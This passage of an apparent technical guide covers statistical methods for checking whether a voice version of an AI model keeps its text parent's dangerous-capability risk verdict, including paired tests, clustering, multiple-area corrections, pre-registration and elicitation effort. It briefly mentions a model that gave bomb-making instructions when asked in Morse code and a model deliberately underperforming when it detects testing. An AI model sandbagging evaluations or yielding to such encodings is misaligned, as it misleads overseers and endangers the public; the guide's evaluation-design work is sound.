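Running each model twice on the same questions shows how much of the variance in the paired difference comes from randomness in the models' answers. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a question, two attempts give different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of a single attempt. Suppose 12% of the hacking results change between two runs of the parent, and 12% between two runs of the voice version. Randomness in each model then contributes 0.06 to the variance of the paired difference, and together these contributions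 make up 0.12 of the total of 0.189. The other 0.069 comes from questions on which the two models have different chances of success.

Following Miller, let $\omega^2$ be this second part, let $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$ be the two models' random parts, and let $K$ be the number of answers per question from each model. Then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_N^2)/K}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 2.5 points with one answer per question, 1.8 with five, and 1.5 with an unlimited number. If the observed difference stayed at −3 points, the 90% interval would be −5.9 to −0.1 with five answers and −5.5 to −0.5 with unlimited answers. Neither interval is inside the 5-point margin, so the developer would need more questions to show equivalence. In a made-up example with 198 questions, Miller calculated that going from one answer per question to ten would lower the smallest detectable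 difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

To use this formula correctly, the developer averages each model's answers for each of the 300 questions, subtracts one model's average from the other's, and calculates the standard error from the 300 differences. Treating the five answers to each question as separate paired items would give 1,500 items and a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small.

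Miller also advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, the model may always solve a question it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise solve 40% of the time. This changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, distinguishes two things a score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The standard error for benchmark accuracy reflects only the randomness in the model's answers. In the hacking example, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points with one answer per question and 0.9 with five. But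 attackers won't limit themselves to the developer's 300 questions, so a risk verdict needs generalized accuracy and its larger standard errors.

NIST demonstrates a method for this with results from 22 models on three benchmarks. A generalized linear mixed model estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but they were less consistent from one attempt to the next on the logic problems. On the table problems, more of the variation was between questions. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the logic test, and adding new ones more with the table test.

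A developer could fit a similar model to a voice study:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \alpha + \beta v + u_j + w_j v,$$

where $v$ is 1 for the voice version and 0 for the parent, $\beta$ is the average effect of the change, $u_j$ reflects how easy question $j$ is, and $w_j$ is the extra effect of the change on that question. NIST found that mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rely on more assumptions. The result is also on a log-odds scale, so the developer has to convert it to percentage points before comparing it with a margin in points.

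Another mistake is to reduce each run to a single overall score. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging AI models to reason for longer helped them solve puzzles that require tracking a changing state. This encouragement raised scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and they reported that two one-sided tests (TOST) were consistent with equivalence within 5 points. But they had only three run-level observations per condition, which they noted were too few for a meaningful bootstrap interval.

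Three scores are too few for a reliable error bar. For GPT-4o without encouragement, the standard deviation across the runs was 1.8 points, but with three observations a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 11. Overall scores also don't show which puzzles the model solved, so a test on them can't pair results by puzzle. Guo and colleagues gave the models up to 5,000 puzzles per condition. A puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would have been much more convincing, since even 2,000 paired puzzles with 20% discordance would give a standard error of 1 point.

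### Questions that share a scenario

Test writers often ask several questions about one scenario, such as five questions about the same computer network. If the voice version mishears the name of a key program, it may fail all five. The formula for $s$ counts these failures as five pieces of evidence when they are only one.

With $g$ questions in each scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results within a scenario, the variance rises by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

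$$1 + (g - 1)\rho.$$

With five questions per scenario and a within-scenario correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 300 questions carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. The standard error in the hacking example grows from 2.5 to 3.7 points, and the 90% interval widens to [−9.1, +3.1]. The voice version still passes the non-superiority test, but by a smaller margin. For 80% power when the models are equal, the developer would need about 1,030 questions instead of 470.

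In a paired study, $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences $D_i$, not between the scores. If a scenario is equally hard in text and speech, its difficulty cancels out of $D_i$. $\rho$ matters when a scenario affects one modality more than the other, as the misheard program name does.

When scenarios vary in size, the developer can calculate a clustered standard error directly:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (D_i - d)\Big)^2},$$

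where $c$ stands for a scenario. Adding up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them prevents five related failures from counting as independent. For single-model scores on a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Adding questions about the same scenarios helps only a little. With 60 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same scenario, going from five questions each to ten doubles the work but raises the effective sample size only from 136 to 162. The developer would gain more by writing new scenarios.

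Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect for single-model scores. On a mathematics test built by varying the details of template problems, the correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time. For coding tasks from the same software project, the correlation was only about 0.04. A developer can't assume a standard correlation, and neither correlation applies directly to the differences between two modalities.

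Clustered error bars can be too narrow when there is little data. When Qiu resampled whole templates to allow for the grouping, the intervals for ten templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. For coding tasks from two projects, they did so 53% of the time. In 2025 simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, clustered standard errors were also too small when there was little data. Qiu raised the coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics test by estimating the correlation from other data and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. A developer could estimate the correlation from an earlier voice model's question-by-question results.

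This correction didn't work well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. Hacking tests often allow many attempts, so developers should be careful with error bars for such scores.

### Several synthetic voices

If four synthetic voices each read all 300 questions, the developer has 1,200 recordings but only 300 questions. It should average the four results for each question before comparing them with the parent's result, just as it would with repeated answers.

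Voices also introduce an error that extra questions can't remove. A model may understand one accent or speaking speed less well than another, which shifts its score on the whole test. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of these shifts and $V$ is the number of voices, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2/V}.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 2 points and, for simplicity, $s$ stays at 2.5. The total standard error is 3.2 points with one voice and 2.7 with four. With one voice and an unlimited number of questions, the standard error would still be 2 points, so the 90% interval would extend at least 3.3 points either side of the observed difference. With 27 voices, the number of English samples OpenAI used for GPT-4o, the voices' contribution would fall to 0.4 points.

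This calculation treats the voices as a random sample of those that users might have. Four voices from one speech generator are hardly a random sample, and they give only a very rough estimate of $\tau$. The developer can leave out the extra term if it states that the result applies only to the four voices it tested.

An average over voices can also hide a risk, because someone seeking help with an attack can use whichever voice the model understands best, including a synthetic one. The developer should publish the score for each voice as well as the average. If one voice scores noticeably higher than the others, the developer can retest it on new questions, because the highest of several scores is often partly luck.

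## Testing several risk areas at once

The calculations so far cover one risk area, but a verdict usually covers several. Suppose a developer compares a voice version with its parent in biology, cybersecurity, persuasion and AI self-improvement, using a non-superiority test at the 5% level in each. Any of the four tests could produce a false pass, and whether the developer needs stricter tests as a result depends on what it wants to claim.

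### When every area has to pass

If the developer will carry the parent's verdict over only when all four areas pass, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, for the same reason that the two halves of TOST need no correction. If the voice version's true hacking score has risen by the full margin or more, the developer can make a false claim only if the hacking test wrongly passes. That happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the results in the other three areas.

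Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, the report version of a 1982 journal article, worked out its properties for buyers who check goods against several standards. One example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Some of the nine measurements were continuous, some were counts, and some were probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would have been very hard to build. The buyer doesn't need one, because the 5% limit holds however the results are correlated. An AI developer can therefore combine a biology quiz with a persuasion test on human listeners without modelling how their results are related.

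FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) takes the same position. A company may have to show that a migraine drug relieves both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Because the drug must succeed on both outcomes, the company tests each one at the usual significance level.

Under this rule, the false-claim rate can reach the full 5%. Berger's results show that this happens when one true score just fails its standard and the others pass easily, as with a voice version that is much worse than its parent in three areas but 5 points better at hacking. The rate can also be far lower. If all four true scores had risen by exactly the margin and the results were independent, the developer would make the false claim only about six times in a million. Because the rule can be this strict, some statisticians have suggested testing each outcome at 6% or 7%. The FDA does not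 accept this, and for non-superiority tests Berger's results are a further reason to refuse.

With equivalence tests, the overall error rate falls even further below 5%, because in a small study even a perfectly equivalent area may fail. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, calculate how much each test's significance level can be raised before the overall rate reaches 5%. In one example with two outcomes, each test could use 7.9%. But people who read a system card will also look at each area on its own, so the developer should keep each test at 5%.

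### When areas count separately

A developer may instead want to certify whichever areas pass and re-test the rest. If all four true scores have risen by exactly the margin and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 18.5%. The chance of a false pass rises in the same way when one success is enough for an overall pass, as when a burn treatment counts as effective if it either speeds up healing or reduces scarring. Requiring only one success would be a poor rule for carrying over a whole risk verdict, since a reassuring biology result doesn't lower a model's hacking risk.

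*Holm's procedure* keeps the chance of any false certificate at 5% or less, whatever the correlation. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 5% divided by four, three, two and one. It stops at the first failure. In this invented example, the hacking p-value comes from the earlier test with 300 questions:

| Area | p-value | Holm's cut-off | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
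| Cybersecurity | 0.0007 | 0.0125 | yes |
| Biology | 0.011 | 0.0167 | yes |
| Persuasion | 0.030 | 0.025 | no |
| AI self-improvement | 0.040 | 0.05 | no, testing has stopped |

Choi and colleagues used Holm's procedure for their 12 language comparisons, which suits a study that makes a separate claim about each model.

All four p-values in the table are below 0.05, so a developer that had planned an all-or-nothing claim could carry over the whole verdict. It would need no correction for multiple tests because it had agreed to claim nothing if any area failed. If one area failed and the developer still announced the other three successes, it would be making separate claims, which do require the correction.

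Alternatively, the developer can fix the order of the areas in advance, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. With the p-values above, all four areas would pass in any order. But an early failure keeps all later areas from passing. In an example from the FDA, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59, so the second doesn't count even though its p-value is 0.001. A developer that doubts its persuasion result should therefore put persuasion last.

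These corrections make it harder to declare a model safe, but in an ordinary difference test they make it harder to detect that a score has risen. A developer that screens four areas for increases and flags only p-values below 0.0125 will miss more real increases than one that uses 0.05, so it shouldn't present the stricter cut-off as extra caution.

### The cost in power

Requiring every area to pass protects against false claims but makes true claims harder to establish. If four independent tests each have 80% power, all four succeed only $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of the time. For all four to succeed 80% of the time, each needs a power of $0.8^{1/4}$, or about 95%. The table uses the hacking example's 5-point margin and 19% discordance rate, and assumes the two models are equally good.

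| Areas | Joint power at 80% each | Power needed in each for a joint 80% | Questions per area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 470 |
| 2 | 64% | 89% | 640 |
| 4 | 41% | 95% | 800 |
| 8 | 17% | 97% | 970 |

One poorly tested risk area can make the whole claim fail. If three areas have 99% power and the fourth has 50%, all four pass less than half the time. *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* gives a medical example with four outcomes of very different strength. For 80% power, a trial needed 37 patients per group if success on any one outcome was enough, but 325 if all four had to succeed.

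The tests are more likely to all pass if their results are positively correlated. If every pair of the four results has a correlation of 0.5, tests with 80% power each pass together about 56% of the time. With perfect correlation, the figure is 80%. Outcomes in a drug trial are often correlated because they come from the same patients, but tests of different AI risk areas use different questions, so a lucky draw of biology questions doesn't raise the hacking score.

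A shared voice can create some correlation between areas. In the earlier example, a voice shifted scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other errors had a standard error of 2.5. If the shift is the same in every area, the correlation is 0.39 with one voice and 0.14 with four. The higher correlation doesn't justify using a single voice, because the extra error lowers the power of every test. A developer should plan as if the areas were independent.

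The true difference between the models has a larger effect on the chance of passing all four tests. With 300 questions per area, a voice version equal to its parent would pass all four only 16% of the time, while one that was 3 points worse in every area would pass 77% of the time.

### Averages and borrowed strength

A developer could avoid most of this cost by averaging the areas and running one test. Suppose the standard error is 2 points in each of three areas and the margin is 5:

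| | Observed change | 90% interval | Non-superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −4 | −7.3 to −0.7 | shown |
| Cybersecurity | −3 | −6.3 to +0.3 | shown |
| Persuasion | +10 | +6.7 to +13.3 | not shown |
| Average | +1 | −0.9 to +2.9 | shown |

The average passes comfortably, although persuasion has clearly risen by more than the margin. Averaging has more statistical power than testing each area separately. If the two models were truly equal, the average would pass more than 99% of the time, while the three separate tests would all pass together only 52% of the time. But a passing average supports a much weaker claim, because a model's poor knowledge of biology does not protect people from its greater persuasiveness.

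The FDA warns of the same problem with outcomes that combine several events, such as heart attack, stroke and death. A drug can improve the combined result while making its most important component worse. Boulaguiem and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated test, based on the overall distance between two sets of averages, can also declare equivalence when one outcome differs substantially.

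A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between separate tests and a single average. It treats the true changes in the different areas as draws from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\lambda$, and pulls each observed change $d_a$ towards the mean:

$$\hat\Delta_a = \mu + \frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + s^2}\,(d_a - \mu).$$

If the areas behave alike, this reduces the error in each estimate. But the amount of pull depends on $\lambda$, and three areas are far too few to estimate it well. With $\mu$ set to 1, the average in the table, a developer that assumes $\lambda$ is 10 points gets an estimate of +9.7 for persuasion. Assuming 1 point treats exceptions as rare and gives +2.8, with a 90% interval from about +1.3 to +4.3, so persuasion now passes even though it is a real exception.

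A hierarchical model, which uses the results of each test to adjust the estimates for the others, is easier to defend when there are many similar tests, such as 20 sets of hacking tasks or several wordings of the same questions. Even then, the developer should check for exceptions, such as the liar puzzles that caused most of the drop in Hsu and colleagues' speech experiment. There is little reason to expect similar changes across biology, cybersecurity and persuasion, especially when a human-sounding voice might affect only persuasion. A developer can publish the hierarchical estimates as a supplement, but should use only an area's own data to judge whether that area passes.

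### Tests that readers don't see

A developer may run more tests than it reports. Suppose it tries every combination of four voices and three prompts, then publishes only the most reassuring result. If the 12 tests were independent and every true score had risen by exactly the margin, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false pass. The real figure would be lower because the combinations share questions, but still well above the 5% for a single test. Choosing among languages, checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training) or margins causes the same problem.

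Small technical choices can change a result. Singh compared two compression methods on eight combinations of model and benchmark, varying the random sample of text that the methods use to tune the compressed model. In five of the eight, the choice of sample could change which method scored higher, so anyone who picked the sample after seeing the scores could have recommended either method.

Testing many voices requires a correction when the developer can choose the best result. If the developer decides in advance that every voice must pass, the intersection-union argument applies again and the test needs no correction. A plan to test only the average over all voices also needs no correction.

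*Advance registration* removes much of this freedom. The developer deposits a dated plan before anyone sees the new version's scores. The plan specifies the checkpoint, voices, languages, prompts, scoring rules, margins and the intended claim. The FDA allows companies to change their analysis plan, with suitable corrections, before they analyse the data, but not after they have learned which patients received which treatment and run the analysis.

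In Singh's audit of compression claims, the registered plan was ambiguous about which margin to use. Singh's first interpretation raised the number of claims based on too few questions from one of 12 to five, and a further ruling reduced it to four. Singh later withdrew the first interpretation in a dated amendment, which brought the count back to one, this time out of 11. Registration didn't prevent the mistake, but readers can see when the rule changed and how much that affected the count. Registration also can't stop a developer from running private trials beforehand, so an outside body should ideally hold back some of the questions until the plan is fixed.

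Another hidden choice is when to stop. Suppose the developer tests a batch of questions, checks the p-value, and adds another batch if the result isn't yet good enough. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, a model exactly at the margin passes about 13% of the time. A *sequential design* corrects for this by making each check stricter. The simplest version sets the p-value threshold at 0.01 for each of five checks, which keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%. Because the checks share data, a threshold of about 0.017 is also strict enough. The developer can then stop early if the evidence is strong, but may need somewhat more questions if it isn't. The developer can also abandon an unpromising study at any point, since doing so never creates a false pass.

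### What to do when one area fails

Suppose three areas pass and persuasion fails. The developer could collect more data, fully re-test persuasion, or give up the whole claim.

More data makes sense when the result is inconclusive. If the observed rise is 2 points with a standard error of 2.5, the 90% interval runs from −2.1 to +6.1, so the true rise could be well inside the margin or just beyond it. Testing again with extra data counts as another check, so a developer that wants this option should plan for it, for example by testing at the 2.5% level both before and after adding questions. More data is unlikely to change the conclusion for persuasion in the table above, where the whole interval is beyond the margin.

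Fully re-testing the failed area fits safety frameworks because developers judge each risk against its own threshold, and a full assessment could show that the voice version is still below the persuasion threshold. This option also focuses expensive expert work on the area with evidence of a problem. To keep the other three verdicts, the developer should have planned for separate claims and used Holm's procedure or a fixed testing order.

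One reason to reject the whole claim after a failure in one area is that the cause may affect the other areas too. For example, the voice version may come from a newer network, or extra training may have weakened its safety behaviour. A clear rise in one area also makes it less safe to rely on the parent's expert red-teaming, which nobody has repeated on the voice version. But rejecting the whole claim after any failure would be wasteful, because if four independent tests each have 80% power, a voice version identical to its parent would fail at least one of them 59% of the time.

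A reasonable plan is to add data once if an area's interval includes the margin, and to re-test the area fully if the interval lies beyond the margin or still includes it after the extra data. If risk has clearly risen in one area, the developer should also look for the cause before relying on the verdicts for the other areas. A more expressive voice, for example, might affect only persuasion. If the developer can't show that the cause is limited to one area, it should re-test all of them.

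## When the new modality is tested less well than text

Error bars account for chance in which questions the developer drew and how the models answered them, but not for poor testing. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A developer may have spent months on elicitation for the parent text model and two days on it for the voice version. The voice version then scores below its real ability, and the worse the testing, the more easily it passes a non-superiority test.

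Suppose the voice version is really 6 points better at hacking than its parent, so it should fail a test with a 5-point margin. With the 19% discordance rate from the hacking example, it would pass this often:

| Points lost to weak testing | 300 questions | 1,200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% |
| 4 | 33% | 77% |
| 8 | 87% | over 99% |

If weak testing lowers the voice version's score by 4 or 8 points, a larger study makes a false pass more likely, because it estimates the wrong difference more precisely.

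Safeguard scores have the same weakness. A voice version will refuse most harmful requests if the testers try only a few clumsy ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release.

### Assay sensitivity

Such a study lacks what drug regulators call *assay sensitivity*. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, defines the term as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. More generally, it is a study's ability to detect a difference if there is one.

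A trial that finds one drug better than another demonstrates its assay sensitivity, which is its ability to detect a difference between treatments. A successful non-inferiority trial doesn't demonstrate this, because two drugs also look alike when neither worked, perhaps because the patients didn't take their pills or would have recovered anyway. In an AI study, the model may have failed to recognize the key term in the audio, or the questions may have been so easy that any model would solve them.

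The FDA also points out that a company trying to show a difference has a strong reason to run a careful trial, since most mistakes hide differences, but a company trying to show the absence of a difference has less reason to prevent those mistakes. It still wants to reduce random error, which widens the confidence interval. By the same logic, an AI developer has a good reason to pay for more questions but little reason to improve the prompts for its voice version. The problem is in one way worse for the AI developer, because sloppiness in a drug trial usually pulls the difference towards zero, whereas neglecting only the voice version pushes the difference in the direction the developer wants and can push it past zero.

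The lower half of TOST catches weak testing of the new modality alone, but not equally weak testing of both versions. Suppose the developer gives each model one attempt at each of 600 questions, with a plain prompt and no tools, and the parent scores 40% and the voice version 38%. If the two models' results differ on 19% of the questions, the 90% interval for the voice score minus the parent score runs from −4.9 to +0.9 points, so the developer can declare the models equivalent within 5 points. But with good prompts and tools, the parent might have reached 60% and the voice version 70%.

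E10 requires two kinds of evidence that a trial had assay sensitivity. Similar trials in the past must have regularly detected the drug's effect, and the company must have run the new trial as carefully as those. The requirement is still current, since the European Medicines Agency tells companies to follow E10 alongside its own 2025 draft. For a voice model, the first kind of evidence would be earlier spoken tests that reliably distinguished stronger models from weaker ones, but a developer may have no such tests for many dangerous capabilities.

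### How large the modality gap is

The *modality gap* is the difference in a model's performance when the same content is presented in another modality. In the speech experiment described earlier, Hsu and colleagues measured this gap for four open models, using spoken and written versions of MMLU's knowledge questions and a set of reasoning puzzles. The table shows how many points lower each model scored with speech than with text.

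| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | about 59 | about 12 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.1 | 2.2 |

No single correction would fit these results, because the model with the smallest gap on puzzles has one of the largest on knowledge. Qwen2-Audio's spoken score on the knowledge questions was below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A developer that saw such a score should suspect a problem with the test before drawing conclusions about the model. In another run by Hsu and colleagues, with 300 of the questions and different settings, the same model scored 33.3% with speech and 55.3% with text, a gap about half as large.

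Test settings can even reverse the gap between text and speech. In a 300-puzzle run, MiniCPM-o scored 6.7 points higher on spoken puzzles than on written ones. The scoring software failed to find an answer in 98 of the model's replies to written puzzles and 51 of its replies to spoken ones, and marked them all wrong.

Transcribing the audio first and giving Qwen2.5-Omni the transcript raised its score on the puzzles by 7.5 points to 67.4%, still 5.3 points below its score with the original text. But on the knowledge questions, the same step lowered its score from 70.2% to 59.2%.

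Models sometimes do better in speech than in text. On the questions where sound could matter, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher in speech. Formatting problems explain only part of that gap. The software could not read 257 of the model's 2,420 text answers, but speech would still have led by almost 24 points if all of them had been right. MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher in speech, with only four unreadable text answers.

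In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned four text models into speech models by training each one with two different methods on 1,604 hours of synthetic spoken requests. They tested the eight resulting models on 4,947 items. With speech, the new models scored on average 25 points lower than the original models had scored with text. About 9 of those points were text ability lost in training, and the other 16 were the gap between text and speech within the same trained model. A developer who compares speech and text only within the trained model will miss the loss from training, which a comparison with the parent model would include.

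The average also mixes two kinds of score. AdvBench, one of the five test sets, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the trained models did almost as well on it in speech as in text. Without AdvBench, the average gap between their published text and speech scores is about 20 points rather than 16.

All these speech models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and a leading company's voice model may well have a smaller gap. For images, there is evidence from the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which shows where the remaining weakness is. The test exaggerates how often such failures occur, because it was built from prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong. Even so,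 the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

### Three causes of a low score

A voice version may score badly because it misheard the question, because it reasoned less well about a question it heard correctly, or because the testers gave it worse prompts and tools. Only the weaker reasoning limits what the model can do with clear speech. A user can correct a mishearing by repeating or spelling out a word, and a determined attacker can supply better prompts and tools.

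Xiang and colleagues describe a model that misheard a question about what people speak in Brittany and answered as if it were about Britain. To check for such errors, the developer can have the voice version transcribe each question in a separate run, then look for lost names, numbers and negations. Confirming with separate transcription software that the audio is clear isn't enough, because the model may still mishear it. Some content is also harder to hear. When Hsu and colleagues checked their recordings with such software, the word error rate was about 3% for three of the puzzle types but 9.7% for the liar puzzles, which are full of names and accounted for most of Qwen2.5-Omni's drop.

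Mishearing can't explain every error. One model in Xiang and colleagues' experiment correctly named the Asian giant hornet when it read a question about the biggest wasp. When it heard the question, it understood it but named the tarantula hawk. Hsu and colleagues found 178 puzzles that Qwen2.5-Omni solved only in text, and the transcription software had got the wording right for 123 of them. They also found that the network's internal activity looked similar for speech and text in the middle layers, but in the last layers the model favoured the correct answer less after hearing these puzzles than after reading them. This suggests that the model took in much of the spoken content but made poorer use of it.

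The developer can test for weaker reasoning by giving the voice version its own transcript as text. If it then solves a question that it failed in speech, the transcript contained enough information to answer it. A simpler check is to score only the questions that the model transcribed correctly, but this removes the ones that are hardest to hear, which are often the most technical. The developer should therefore report both this score and the score on all questions.

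A model may also lose some ability when it speaks its answers. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, trained small models on matched data to continue a recording. Models that produced internal text as they spoke were substantially more coherent than those that produced only sound. A developer can check for this loss by having the model answer some of the spoken questions in writing.

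Testers can check whether poorer prompts or tools explain a gap by giving both versions the same instructions, time limits, tools and scoring rules, and by counting the answers that the scoring software could not read. When Hsu and colleagues ran the puzzles with shared instructions and one scoring rule, the transcript route scored 2.6 points below the original text, with a 95% interval from 5.4 points below to 0.1 above. Direct speech was still 12.6 points below text, so worse instructions were not the main reason for that gap. Missing tools can matter more than wording. For example, GPT-Live's voice model can pass hard requests to a text model, and testers might switch that ability off.

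With images, misperception seems to be the main problem. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, attributes about 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and 1% to reasoning alone. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separates perception from reasoning by having a model first describe each picture and then solve the puzzle from the descriptions. The model sees only one picture at a time while describing them, since a description of all of them together could reveal the pattern.

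### Two modalities, two levels of effort

These checks explain individual failures. To find out whether one version was tested less thoroughly overall than the other, the developer can test both at two levels of effort. The low level might use a plain prompt and no tools, while the high level might use the best prompt the testers can find, every tool the version can use, and more time to reason. The testers should develop the prompts on separate practice questions, because choosing the best of 50 prompts on the test questions would inflate the score.

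Here is an invented result:

| | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Voice | 38% | 42% | 4 points |
| Gap | 2 points | 18 points | 16 points |

With little effort, the versions look almost the same. With more, an 18-point gap opens up. Statisticians call the 16-point difference between the two gains an *interaction*. To estimate it, the developer runs all four combinations on the same questions and calculates for each question

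$$I_i = (T_i^{\text{high}} - T_i^{\text{low}}) - (V_i^{\text{high}} - V_i^{\text{low}}),$$

where $T_i$ and $V_i$ are 1 if the text or voice version solved question $i$ and 0 if it did not. The average of these values is the interaction, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is its standard error. With 300 questions, the standard errors of the two gaps might be 2.5 and 3.0 points. If the gaps were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of 3.9 points and a 90% interval from 9.6 to 22.4.

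A non-superiority test would miss this. The upper end of the interval for voice minus text is +2.1 points at low effort and −13.1 at high effort, so the voice version passes both times, and by far more at high effort. The voice version would look safest if the developer compared a quick test of it with the parent's high-effort score, which the developer may already have from the original assessment. In that comparison, the voice version would score 22 points below its parent.

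The interaction shows that the testers' methods helped the text version much more than the voice version, but not why. The voice version may be unable to use the tools or follow a long chain of reasoning, in which case 42% is close to its limit. Or the testers may have refined their prompts on the parent and then read them aloud to the voice version. If another two weeks of work on spoken prompts raised the voice score to 57%, the second explanation would be right.

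A small interaction can also occur when both versions are tested poorly. If both gain 4 points, the "high" effort may have been poor for both. The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the success rate rises from 40% to 60% for text and from 10% to 20% for voice. Text gained twice as many points, but the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.25 for both, so there is no interaction on the odds-ratio scale. The developer should choose the scale in advance, as it does the margin.

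### Making the effort comparable

The simplest remedy is to give each version the same reasoning time, tools, number of attempts and hours of expert work. Outsiders can easily check this. Outside testers also need equal access to both versions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send inputs and read outputs, and they know very little about the model. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and get comprehensive information about it. The paper treats the time allowed for testing as a separate aspect of access. A developer could promise the same level of access and the same number of weeks for both versions.

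But an equal budget may achieve less in the new modality. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Testers have also had years to learn what works in text. The FDA warns that a drug may look less effective only because the company gave too little of it, and says that a convincing comparison sometimes requires several doses. A developer can likewise test several levels of effort. If the voice score rises from 38% to 42%, then 49%, then 55% as testers keep doubling their effort, it is still climbing, and 55% is not the model's limit.

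A fairer rule is for the testers to work on each version until they stop making progress. They might stop when two rounds of changes in a row each add less than 1 point on the practice questions. This will usually mean more work on the voice version. The testers may still run out of ideas before finding everything the model can do, and outsiders can't verify that they followed the rule without a log of what they tried.

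Published safety frameworks contain promises of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that commits to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". But the commitment applies only if preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous level of ability. A voice version that scores low on a poor preliminary test would therefore never get the better test. The same developer says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, and it could naturally add a similar promise for speech.

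Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on similar tasks, can reveal more of its abilities than better prompts do. After 2,000 training steps, one of the models that Xiang and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B answered 27.9% of spoken science questions correctly, barely better than guessing. After 10,000 steps, it answered 56.3% correctly. Its score on the written questions stayed between 87% and 88%. Over all five test sets, the gap between written and spoken scores fell from 40.9 points to 19.0. A tester who stopped at 2,000 steps would have greatly underestimated what the model could learn to do with speech.

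The drawback of fine-tuning is that the tested model is no longer the one the developer released. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so the higher score is the relevant one. If users can reach the model only through the developer's own service, they may have no way to unlock the ability that the score reflects, so it is better to treat the score as an upper estimate. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, as it did with text performance in the same experiment, so the developer should use the better of the scores from before and after. A model might also underperform deliberately if it can tell that it is being tested, and equal budgets don't prevent that.

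### Checking that the test can detect a rise

Adding transcription as an extra arm of the study lets the developer quickly estimate how much of the model's ability speech testing misses. When Xiang and colleagues put transcription software in front of the original Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 84.8% of the spoken science questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the trained speech model. But the transcript can't replace direct speech in the study. In Hsu and colleagues' shared-instruction run, transcription corrected 219 of 1,000 puzzle answers but made 119 correct answers wrong. It also removes tone and background sound, which are the new modality's main advantage over text.

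If users of the voice version can type a request instead of speaking it, the developer should judge the risk by whichever score is higher, spoken or typed. If the product accepts only speech and the model scores much higher on transcripts than on spoken requests, the developer has reason to check for a speech recognition problem before trusting the low spoken score.

A *positive control* tests assay sensitivity directly. According to the FDA, a trial meant to show that a new drug doesn't cause a certain side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. If that drug's patients don't show the side effect either, the trial couldn't have detected it.

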